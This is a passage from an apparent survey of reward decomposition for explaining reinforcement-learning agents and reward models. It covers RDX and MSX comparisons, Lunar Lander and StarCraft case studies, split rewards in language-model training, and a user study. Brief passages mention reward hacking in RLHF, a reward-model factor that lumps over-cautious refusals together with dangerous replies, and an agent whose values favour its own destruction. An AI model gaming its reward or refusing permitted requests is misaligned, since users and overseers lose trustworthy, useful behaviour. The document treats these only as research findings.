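At the other extreme, every difference is positive, so there are no drawbacks to outweigh. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are then empty, which means that the agent expects the preferred action to be better in every respect. Their formula doesn't quite give this result, because d is 0 and an empty set's total of 0 is not greater than that. A program that follows the formula literally would keep one reason. Similarly, if v equals d, no set of drawbacks can meet the formula's condition, since even all of them together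 don't exceed v. Exact ties are rare among learned values, but the all-positive case needs its own rule.

The MSX can also change abruptly, which is a more practical weakness. If the robot's estimate for lateness moved from −4.5 to −3.4, d would fall to 3.9 and running flat would be enough on its own. Collision would drop out of the MSX, although its difference would still be +3. In the RDX, one bar would shrink and the other four would stay the same. A reader comparing explanations from two similar states should therefore check the RDX before concluding that the agent's reasons have changed.

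Erwig and colleagues checked how much the MSX shortens explanations for their fruit-collecting agent. When they compared moving right with moving up, the four drawbacks totalled 0.20 and the three largest advantages totalled 0.22, so three fruits were enough to justify the move. When they compared right with left, one fruit's advantage of 0.14 outweighed drawbacks of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. But eight of the agent's nine reward types represented fruits in different places, and a move often matters mainly for the nearest fruit. The MSX may shorten explanations less when all parts of the reward respond to the same action.

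Both measures are still in use. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues applied them to their codec-selection agents in 2024, and the 2026 survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* presents them as the measures for explaining a preference between two actions.

### When the parts do not simply add up

The RDX relies on the total being a sum. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) removes this restriction. Its agent first predicts quantities that people can understand, such as how its speed will change or whether it will land safely. A second network then combines these predictions into a Q-value, not necessarily by adding them.

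The program splits a preference into parts with a technique called integrated gradients. It moves in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the preferred one. Along the way, it averages how strongly the Q-value responds to each prediction, then multiplies this average by the difference in that prediction. Suppose the second network multiplies two predictions, x and y. For the preferred action they are 2 and 3, so its Q-value is 6. For the rejected action both are 1, so its Q-value is 1. The response to x equals y, which averages 2 along the way, so x contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The response to y equals x, which averages 1.5, so y contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. The contributions add up to 5, the full difference between the Q-values, and the program can compute an MSX from them as before.

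### A stricter rule from 2009

The idea of a smallest sufficient explanation is older than its use with split rewards. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) explained the output of planning programs that are given the exact rules of their environment. One program recommended courses to computer science students, and another chose prompts to help people with dementia wash their hands.

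Each explanation lists situations that the recommended action leads to, with the expected number of visits to each. In one explanation given to a student, taking two particular courses was expected to lead to completing all six required electives by the final term about 0.86 times. Multiplying a situation's expected visits by its reward gives one term of the action's value. To test whether a set of terms is sufficient, the program counts those terms in full and gives every omitted term the lowest reward it could have had. The set is sufficient if the total still exceeds the Q-value of every other action.

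Both halves of this rule tend to make explanations longer. Erwig and colleagues point out that an action may be better than each of the alternatives for unrelated reasons, so the explanation has to include all of them. The courier robot might prefer recharging to delivering at once because of its battery, and prefer recharging to standing still because of lateness. A pairwise explanation needs only the reasons that apply to the alternative the owner asked about.

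Juozapaitis and colleagues note that assuming the worst about omitted terms makes explanations even longer. Suppose, in a loose adaptation to the courier robot, that each of its five penalties could be as bad as −10. If the explanation leaves out lateness, the value of recharging drops from −14 to −17.5, which is below the −17 for delivering at once. Leaving out any other penalty lowers the value further, so the explanation needs all five, whereas MSX⁺ needs two. The longer explanation would also fail to identify lateness as a drawback, because it would include how late recharging makes the parcel but not that delivering at once would be quicker.

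None of these papers tests the two methods on the same problems, so the claim about length is supported only by argument. Khan and colleagues' explanations were in fact fairly short. Of 182 explanations for course advice, 134 needed one of the four possible terms and 48 needed two. Explanations for 382 randomly chosen handwashing states needed between two and six of 19 terms. Decisions between actions of similar value needed more terms. In the course problem, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent of the best when one term was enough, and 81 per cent when two were needed.

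The case for comparing pairs of actions is stronger, because users asked for it. Khan and colleagues showed 37 students the program's course recommendations and collected 111 ratings of its explanations. In 65 of these, the student understood the explanation without further information. Most of those who wanted more asked for the figures for other actions or where the probabilities came from. Students repeatedly wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they would have chosen. The researchers then extended the program to fill in the same terms for the student's preferred action, for comparison with the recommended one.

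### The Lunar Lander case study

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the RDX and MSX on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. At each step it fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. According to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Lunar Lander*, the agent gains 100 points for coming to rest and loses 100 for crashing or leaving the frame. It also loses 0.3 points for each step it fires the main engine and 0.03 for each step it fires a side engine.

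An agent that received only these rewards would get little guidance before the end of a flight. The simulator therefore adds four shaping rewards, which are meant to speed up learning, for getting closer to the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with the legs. The researchers gave separate values to these four rewards and to crashing, landing safely, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. They also built an interface that lets users step through a recorded flight and see the RDX and MSX for any two actions.

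They examined drDQN and drDSARSA, the two agents that learned to land, and compared firing the main engine with doing nothing in one state near the pad. They thought avoiding a crash should matter most there, but to their surprise, the shaping rewards for velocity and distance to the pad dominated the MSX. They report that the shaping rewards also drove the agents' decisions at most other points, while the real goals of the task hardly mattered.

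That finding is easy to overinterpret, because an RDX compares two actions for a single step, after which the agent follows its usual policy. The simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so a competent agent can correct for one missed engine burn almost immediately. The expected crash penalty may therefore be nearly the same for both actions, even if the penalty strongly shaped the policy during training. Only retraining the agent without the penalty would show whether it would fly differently.

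MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm and engines with adjustable thrust. Because a continuous range of actions offers no obvious second action to compare, they instead measured each sub-reward's influence, defined as how much the critic's suggested change to an action would differ without that sub-reward. Like the RDX, this measure ignores rewards that the agent will collect whatever it does. Over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent might be relying on them too much. The crash penalty's influence started high and fell during training.

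The interface also helped to explain why the HRA agent crashed. Shortly before one crash, the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine. According to the RDX, this was because doing nothing had smaller expected penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent was ending its flights early to reduce its penalties, and they blamed HRA's learning rule. But the agent sometimes crashed by toppling over and sometimes ended its flight by climbing out of the frame. Climbing normally takes engine power, so saving fuel is unlikely to explain the flights that ended that way.

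Another oddity was that some of HRA's component values were large and positive for sub-rewards that the researchers described as pure penalties. They traced this to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. Adam adapts its step size, which can push an estimate slightly above zero early in training. The agent then uses that estimate in its learning targets, where the error can grow. The error would be hard to detect from a total Q-value, because a correct total can be positive or negative.

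Juozapaitis and colleagues used the velocity penalty as their example, but it may not be a pure penalty. In the standard simulator's code, *lunar_lander.py*, the velocity term depends on the change in speed since the last step, so it is positive whenever the craft slows down. The researchers used a modified simulator, and a positive value is clearly an error only if their version changed this term. They also didn't report a run with another optimiser, which would have tested their diagnosis.

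The crash penalty is a clearer example because it can never be positive. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their agent's estimates of it tended to drift back and forth across zero once the agent had learned to land. The drift was worst when they gave the agent a small memory of past steps. They corrected it by capping the learning target at zero and penalising positive estimates. This didn't improve the agent's flying, but it made the crash estimates easier to interpret.

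Juozapaitis and colleagues drew these Lunar Lander findings from case studies of the method they invented, not from controlled tests. They didn't count how often each pattern occurred or compare engineers who used the interface with engineers who didn't. The examples show that an expert can find faults this way, but not how often one would.

### What an RDX certifies

Lin and colleagues call explanations of this kind certificates for the agent's preferences. They certify only that the agent, by its own estimates, rates one action above another in a given state, and by what amounts. Each RDX compares one pair of actions, so showing that an action is the best of four requires three RDXs, one for each alternative.

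A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) of an agent's choice is valid even when the agent's estimates are wrong. Lin and colleagues give an example from Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and fails if the cart leaves the track. When the cart was near the right-hand edge, the agent pushed it left, and the main reason in the MSX was the cart's position. The researchers then mirrored the state so that the cart was near the left-hand edge. The agent still pushed left, towards failure, and the main reason in the MSX was now the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how much the left-hand edge mattered, presumably because it had rarely been there.

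They found a more serious mistake in a two-lane strategy game built on StarCraft II. The enemy was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent had enough resources to defend, but it added only one building there and lost its base. The MSX showed that the agent chose this action because of the damage it expected to inflict later in the top lane. In training, its opponent had never beaten it with an attack like this. The explanation gave the agent's reason correctly, but recognizing that the reason was bad required knowledge of the game.

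An RDX also doesn't show which features of the state produced the estimates. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing in the Atari game Gopher. The estimate for moving left without firing was 0.396 higher for the reward connected with the gopher and 0.047 lower for the one connected with the ground. The gopher reward therefore explains the choice not to fire, but the RDX doesn't show what on the screen made that reward's estimate higher.

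The courier robot's owner has the same problem with the +3 for collisions. The robot may expect more collisions on a low battery because it would have to take a short cut through a crowded lobby. Or it may have learned that corridors are busy at this hour and will be quieter once it has recharged. Either reason would give the same RDX, and the owner could tell them apart only by changing the battery level or the hour and computing the differences again.

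## Where the sub-rewards come from, and what they leave unexplained

An RDX takes its list of sub-rewards as given. In most of the studies described so far, the designer had written the reward as a sum of terms, and each term became a sub-reward. If only the total is available, a learning algorithm can search for parts that add up to it. A language model can also rewrite the source code, when it is available, to return the parts separately.

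### The designer's own terms

If the sub-rewards are the terms the designer wrote into the reward, a program only has to record each one before adding them up. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses terms that an onlooker could check. A simulated flying robot earned 1 point for picking a flat landing site and another if the site was also coloured instead of grey. A simulated robot arm earned 1 point for grasping a cube and none for a bowl, plus up to 1 point depending on the object's colour.

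Designers usually write reward terms to make training work, though, and one term can have several meanings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxi simulation in which each move subtracts 1 point, which a reader could interpret as a penalty for using fuel or for taking time. Running out of fuel and taking an invalid action both carry a penalty of 100 points.

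Ruggeri and colleagues show that a designer can also split a reward by event. The designer lists events so that every step of the simulation belongs to exactly one of them and each event always brings the same reward. The taxi's events include picking up the passenger, dropping them off, refuelling, getting stuck in traffic and failing. The sub-reward for an event is the full reward on the steps where it happens and 0 on all others. The expected reward at any future step is then the sum of each event's probability times its reward. An explanation can therefore show probabilities, which the researchers consider particularly easy to interpret.

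### Parts learned from the total

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the parts of a reward from their sum alone. Its example is Monster-Treasure, a small grid where the agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for bumping into a moving monster. The obvious split has one part for the treasure and one for the monster, but two halves of the total reward also add up correctly, as do the whole reward and a part that is always 0.

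To rule out such splits, the researchers require each part to depend on as little information about the state as possible, and no part's features to be a subset of another's. The treasure part depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster part depends on those of the agent and the monster. In the half-and-half split, both parts depend on all three positions, so the split meets neither requirement.

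The algorithm, RD², gives each part i a mask, which is a list of numbers mᵢ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each feature l the part can use. A network then predicts the part, r̂ᵢ, from the masked features and the action. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

(r − Σᵢ r̂ᵢ)²

Σᵢ log Σₗ mᵢₗ

−Σ log Σₗ max(0, mᵢₗ − mⱼₗ), over every pair of different parts i and j

The first is small when the predicted parts add up to the real reward r, the second when the masks let little through, and the third when each mask includes features that the other leaves out.

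In Monster-Treasure, the masks settled on the right features, and the errors in both parts fell towards zero. Lin, Yang and colleagues list predictions for the four possible cases:

| Event | True treasure part | Learned | True monster part | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Monster only | 0 | −0.14 | −2 | −1.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Both | 2 | 1.92 | −2 | −1.84 |

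The last two rows are the most impressive because the algorithm distinguishes the two cases even though the total reward is 0 in both. The small errors may matter more in a component Q-value, which adds up many steps. If the treasure sub-reward were 0.11 too high on every uneventful step, the excess could approach 11 at a discount of 0.99, far more than the treasure is worth. Most of this excess would cancel out in an RDX if the episode lasted equally long after either action.

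On Atari games, where the algorithm worked from images, it separated the sub-rewards less cleanly. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching the gopher. The sub-reward that the researchers associate with the ground was higher in two example frames where the agent caught the gopher (0.21 and 0.24) than in two where it filled a hole (0.12 and 0.11), so it would be wrong to interpret it as the reward for filling holes.

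Lin, Yang and colleagues show eight such frames but don't report how often the split was right over a whole game. Agents trained with the learned parts improved faster than those using Rainbow, a strong version of deep Q-learning. Peer reviewers for the NeurIPS conference questioned the unusual choice of games and asked what would happen with more than two parts. Most raised their scores after the researchers replied.

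Learned sub-rewards also have no names. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* builds on the same ideas, and after training, its researchers had to check by hand which sub-reward corresponded to the gopher.

### Parts written by a language model

TalkToAgent, the system that Kim and colleagues built to answer questions about a water-tank controller, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to rewrite the reward code. The prompt briefly describes the tanks and asks for a short name for each part of the reward. If the new code crashes, a second copy of the model suggests a correction and the first tries again.

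The original reward function was already a sum of three terms: the squared error in the water level of each of two tanks, and a penalty for changing the pump voltages abruptly. Splitting it took little more than listing the terms separately instead of adding them. A reward with nested conditions, or with terms that multiply each other, would be harder to split.

Kim and colleagues don't report how often the split was right. Their headline accuracy of 96.7 per cent is for matching users' questions to the right explanation tool, such as one for feature importance or expected outcomes. The system also includes an evaluator that looks for misunderstood requests, but its prompt covers only alternative policies that the language model writes, not reward functions. An automatic test could run the original and split reward functions on recorded steps and compare the totals. This would catch a missing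 term but not a misleading split, because misleading parts can still add up to the right total.

### One policy, many explanations

Suppose an engineer adds any function f of the state and action to one sub-reward and subtracts it from another:

R₁′ = R₁ + f and R₂′ = R₂ − f

The total reward is the same on every step, so every policy earns exactly what it did before and the best policy is still the best. The component Q-values do change. If F(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of f after taking action a in state s, then:

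Q₁′ = Q₁ + F and Q₂′ = Q₂ − F

In an RDX comparing actions a₁ and a₂, the first difference rises by F(s, a₁) − F(s, a₂) and the second falls by the same amount.

The courier robot's owner could therefore get a very different explanation of the same decision. Suppose the part called "running flat" charges the robot a one-off 5 points for recharging before this delivery, and the part called "lateness" pays the 5 points back at the same moment. The last column shows the RDX before the change:

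| Sub-reward | Recharge first | Deliver at once | Difference | Old difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running flat | −6.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| Collision | −2.0 | −5.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Wear | −2.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Lateness | −1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Energy cost | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −14.0 | −17.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

Running flat was the main reason for recharging and is now the main reason against it, while lateness used to count against recharging and now counts for it. The minimal sufficient explanation changes from "the robot recharges because of running flat and collisions, despite lateness" to "the robot recharges because of collisions, despite running flat." By choosing other shifts, the engineer could produce any five differences that add up to +3.

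Testing the learned values cannot show which explanation is better, because drQ's convergence theorem applies to both splits and the component Q-values can match the collected sub-rewards perfectly in either case. The values are correct for the sub-rewards as the program defines them, so how good an explanation is depends on whether those definitions fit the sub-rewards' names.

RD²'s requirements remove some of this freedom. Lin, Yang and colleagues discuss a split in which one part is the full reward plus a function of the agent's position and the other is the negative of that function. Their rules exclude this split because the second part uses only features that the first part also uses. But the rules would still allow adding such a function to the treasure part and subtracting it from the monster part, because both parts already depend on the agent's position and would need no new features.

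### When readers can trust the labels

Anyone who can read the program can easily see that the altered courier reward is mislabelled, because the part called "running flat" gives a penalty when the battery is not flat. A label is trustworthy if its part is non-zero only when the named event happens. Splitting by event guarantees this, so no reward can move between the parts once the designer has fixed the list of events. The designer still has to choose that list. In Monster-Treasure, for example, finding the treasure while hitting the monster would need its own event, with a reward of 0.

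Other rewards measure a quantity that is rarely exactly zero, such as the error in a tank's water level. For these, a reader can check whether each part depends only on the features its name refers to. If the two tanks' parts share no features and the tanks' levels can vary independently, only a constant can be moved from one part to the other. In a task that never ends, that constant adds the same amount to every action's component Q-value, so it cancels out in an RDX. If episodes can end, an action that prolongs the episode collects the constant more times, so it may not cancel.

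Labels are least reliable when the sub-rewards share many features or when a person chose the labels after seeing how the sub-rewards behaved. Labels for terms that the designer wrote before training are more reliable, though a reader may still mistake a shaping reward called "distance" for a goal.

### Which features matter

Even good labels don't show which features produced each value, as in the earlier Gopher example. Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other explanation methods. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* directly addresses the missing features.

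The researchers first used a standard tool that maps which areas of an image most affect a network's output. They applied it to an agent playing Gopher with a separate Q-value for each of the two rewards. When the agent filled a hole, the map for the ground reward highlighted the scoreboard, which changes as an effect of the reward and does not cause it. They then trained the agent to predict each immediate reward as well, which lowered its score by 7.6 per cent. Maps of these predictions highlighted more relevant areas, though not precisely.

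Their main method, R-Mask, learns a mask for each part much as RD² does. It also trains the network to give the same internal description of a frame when the researchers disturb things that should not matter, such as the scoreboard. To test the masks, they compared the agent's action on the full image with its action on the masked image:

| Game | Version | Same action | Share of the state kept |
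|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 |
| Gopher | Without pressure for small, separate masks | 79.9% | 0.488 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Without pressure for small, separate masks | 88.2% | 0.932 |

In Gopher, the smaller masks were also more faithful. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks that preserved 88 per cent of the agent's actions removed almost nothing from the image, so they explain very little. R-Mask's smaller masks changed about a third of the actions.

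Interdependent rewards reportedly cause difficulties in Ms. Pac-Man. Eating an energy pill earns 1 point, but it also lets the player eat ghosts for 5 points each, so the pill is hard to assign to a single sub-reward.

### When the reward should arrive

A component Q-value also adds up rewards over time. Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or fly up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, instead shows a list of discounted rewards for each step:

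| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers to go down only because it gets the coins sooner that way. Splitting the reward by time also avoids arbitrary labels, because each reward arrives at a definite step.

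This method's network has one output for each of the next N rewards and a final output for all later rewards combined. After each step, the first output moves towards the reward that the agent just received. Each of the others moves towards the discounted value of the output before it, estimated for the best action in the next state. The target for the final output also includes that output's own discounted value for the same state and action. Towers and colleagues found that training the network only on the sum of its outputs did not produce the correct individual rewards, since many sequences of rewards have the same sum.

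They retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way. The new agents scored slightly higher than the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example) and ran about 10 per cent fewer steps per second. The explanations describe only the retrained agents, whose Q-values were close to the originals' but not identical.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the method compared the agent's reward forecasts for firing and for doing nothing. The agent expected a reward soon if it fired and a similar reward a little later if it waited. After that, the two forecasts were almost the same. The total Q-values would show only that firing was slightly better, not that waiting merely delayed the reward.

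Ruggeri and colleagues leave the policy as it is and train a separate predictor for each event. Let Q_h be the discounted number of times an event should happen from now until step h. The probability of the event at exactly step h is then:

(Q_h − Q_{h−1}) / γ^h

Their taxi has a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck on every move, which uses fuel without moving it. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it shows refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and the pickup only from step 18. The forecasts therefore show that the policy changes its plan between 9 and 10 units of fuel. In another state, the forecast for the best action shows about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, which can't be seen from the total Q-value.

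The simulation was small enough to compute the exact probabilities. The average squared error was at most about 0.0006 for any event, but most events have a probability near zero at most steps and are easy to predict then. The largest errors were much worse, especially for actions that the policy rejects, and explaining why the taxi didn't go another way requires forecasts for those actions. For drop-offs, the largest errors averaged 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for rejected ones over ten training runs.

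### Actions that are too small to interpret

A correct explanation of a single step may be useless if the robot moves in tiny steps. Lu and colleagues point out that if several objects lie to the left of a gripper, "move left" doesn't show which one the robot will grasp. They therefore make each action a complete movement, such as "grasp here" or "land here", and the robot chooses the place from a camera image. For each sub-reward, a network gives every pixel a component Q-value. The robot adds up the values at each pixel and acts at the one with the highest total.

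The robot arm chose the best available object in 90.9 per cent of its grasps, against 87.6 per cent for ordinary Q-learning on the same task. To explain a choice, an RDX compares the chosen pixel with the pixel that would be best for colour alone or shape alone. A program turns the results into sentences or passes them to ChatGPT, which answers users' questions about them. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped people understand the robot better.

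One of their examples shows why such a test would be useful. The arm chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The red cube's shape value is 0.229 higher than the other cube's, but both earn the same reward for shape. The difference must have another cause, such as the chance that the suction cup fails, the grasps that would follow or an error in the estimate. ChatGPT's answer in the example contains only the fact that the red cube has the higher shape value.

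The text the researchers gave ChatGPT also contains mistakes. It lists the difference in shape as −0.279 instead of −0.229. For another pair of pixels, it shows the chosen pixel as worse in both colour and shape, although that pixel has the higher total. A program could have caught both mistakes by checking that the differences add up to the gap between the totals.

### Splitting the reward to train language models

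Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The reward may come from automatic checks that, for example, an answer is correct and in the right format. It may also come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Recent work splits these rewards to train the language model better and to explain the scores.

A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and adds up each one's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals vary. Responses with a positive result become more likely. *GDPO* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, makes the same calculation for each reward separately and adds up the results afterwards. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies this method to the design of molecules, gives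 the formula for reward m of response j:

A_j^(m) = (r_j^(m) − μ^(m)) / (σ^(m) + ε)

Here μ is the group's average for that reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An invented group of four responses shows the difference, leaving out ε and a final rescaling:

| Response | Correct | Right format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
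| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats A, B and C alike because they have the same total. GDPO gives A the most credit because correct answers are rarer in this group. *GDPO* reports better results than GRPO in every setting tested, including five training runs in which a small model learned to use software tools.

*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that responses with equal total rewards can receive different updates under this kind of method. The courier robot's engineer could move 5 points between sub-rewards without changing the best policy, but under GDPO the same move can change what the model learns. The split is therefore part of the training method as well as a description of the reward.

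Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, split the reward by skill. Their language-model agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as science experiments in a text-based world. After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of subtasks, and each subtask receives a share of the reward:

share of subtask k = R × (grade_k − 1) / Σ_j (grade_j − 1)

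With a reward of 0.4 and grades of 5 and 2, the shares are 0.32 and 0.08. The model also marks the step that decided each subtask, and training concentrates the subtask's credit around that step.

The success rate, or a similar score, was 11.5 points higher than with GRPO in the science world and 9.8 points higher in a game of crossing a frozen lake. Gains on two research and question-answering tasks were within the noise. The method also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and retry them, so the split may account for only part of the improvement.

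The shares always add up to the real reward, so the model can't raise its own reward by giving high grades. Nothing checks that the model divides the reward correctly, though. If an attempt earns a reward of 0, every subtask gets a share of 0 regardless of the grades. Terzolo and colleagues wrote the lists of subtasks by hand and needed several tries for each task.

### Splitting the reward to explain language models

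A reward model usually gives one score to a finished response. Splitting that score can show why the response did well, but not how much reward to expect from each word the language model could have written. So unlike component Q-values, the split scores explain the reward but not the policy.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe in words which features of a response affected the score a reward model gave it. To improve the descriptions, they rewrote the response to change a feature and observed how the score changed. The descriptions also revealed possible biases in the reward model, and retraining it on examples designed to correct them made it harder to exploit on standard tests.

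*reward-lens* (2026) instead divides the score among the reward model's internal components. The final score is a weighted sum of the network's last internal signals, so a program can calculate how much each component adds to it. That amount doesn't show how the score would change if the component did, so the software also includes patching, which replaces internal signals from one response with those from another and measures the effect.

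*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) learns a large set of factors and labels each one from the responses that activate it. One factor activates on both a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon and step-by-step instructions for violence. Its label, "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply", covers both failures, so a reader who sees only the factor's value can't tell whether the response was too cautious or dangerous.

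*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a bad response to the training examples behind its high reward. It looks for examples whose features, in a weighted average, match those of the response. Different averages can match equally well, so this method can also give more than one explanation for the same score.

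## What people learn from being shown the parts of the reward

The checks described so far compare an explanation with the agent. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to show it to them and test what they learned. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes one such experiment more fully than the first report, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course.

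### A strategy game with four kinds of explanation

The researchers built a simple game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map. Each quarter of the map holds one object, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city, and the tank must attack one of the four. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent learned with drSARSA and had six sub-rewards, which counted damage and destruction separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

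One group saw no explanation. Another saw saliency maps, images that brighten the parts of the input that most affect a Q-value. The researchers made these by altering one property of an object, for example from friend to enemy, and measuring how much the Q-value changed. A third group saw reward bars, a bar chart of the component Q-values with six bars for each of the four actions. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

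Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they first saw only the map, predicted what the tank would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation, so their predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations, not whether they could read the current one. At the end, each person described how the agent worked. The researchers gave full marks to descriptions that said the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

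People who saw both explanations described the agent better than people who saw none. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100. A difference this large would occur about once in 200 experiments if the explanations had no effect (p = 0.005). People who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence from the same comparison for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Neither explanation on its own produced a significant improvement over no explanation, so the result for bars depends partly on people who also saw saliency maps.

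The descriptions also differed in content. Thirty-six of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score had seen bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps.

However, people who saw the bars reported more mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps. The averages differed by about half a standard deviation (effect size 0.54).

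### Predicting the next action

No single type of explanation was best at every decision. At four of the 14, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three others, people who saw no explanation did best and people who saw both did worst. One person without an explanation got one of these three right by reasoning that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations had up to 24 bars to study, each with five saliency maps, and some tried to take everything into account.

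Bars did seem to help when an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, whereas most people expected it to defend a friendly city from them. Only 19 people predicted one such decision correctly, and 68 per cent of them had seen bars. They could have learned from earlier bars that destroying a fort was worth more.

Many people who had seen bars predicted the action by imagining which bars would be tallest. Those who had seen only bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues found no clear evidence that this way of reasoning improved predictions overall. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a similar narrowing of attention. When a robot told people which feature of the reward it didn't understand, they demonstrated that feature carefully but were less careful about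 the others.

### The over-cautious agent

After training, the agent seemed to attack friendly objects only when it had no other choice, but its bars often showed a large expected penalty for damaging friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues called this flaw "paranoia" and traced it to SARSA, which estimates values for a policy that includes random exploratory actions. During training, the agent acted at random at least one time in ten, and some of its random attacks hit friends.

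An invented calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two of the four objects on every map are friendly, so that an agent exploring one time in ten hits a friend one time in 20. Each hit costs 100 points, and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the experiment. If the game never ended, the expected penalty from the next step onwards would be:

100 × 0.05 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 45

The bars for every action would then include a 45-point penalty that the finished agent never incurs. The penalty would cancel out in an RDX if it were the same for every action, but an attack that gets the tank killed avoids all later penalties, so dying would look 45 points better than it is. The person who wrote the highest-scoring description noticed something like this, writing that by the third decision the agent had "assigned a positive point value to destroying itself in the long term".

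The bars showed the estimates that the agent used to choose its actions, so they correctly explained why it might prefer a fight it would not survive. They were wrong as a forecast of how much damage the finished agent would do to its friends, though part of the penalty may have been real, because the tank has to attack something even when every object on the map is friendly. To measure the error, the researchers would have had to let the finished agent play on and add up what it lost.

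Only eight people described the flaw, and all eight had seen bars. About half the participants saw bars, so if bars made no difference, all eight would come from that half about once in 256 experiments. Still, only about one in eight of the people who saw bars described the flaw. One of them thought the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. That was a reasonable guess, but the bars didn't show that the penalty came from random moves in training.

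### Choosing which decisions to show

The strategy game was short enough for people to see every decision. An agent that drives for hours makes far too many, so someone has to select a few. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, does this automatically. It records the agent at work and gives each state an importance score:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The score is high in critical states, where the worst action would lose much of the future reward. HIGHLIGHTS then shows short clips of the agent around the highest-scoring states as a global explanation. Researchers can also select states by a single kind of outcome. In user studies with 270 people, *xSRL* used the states with the highest estimated risk.

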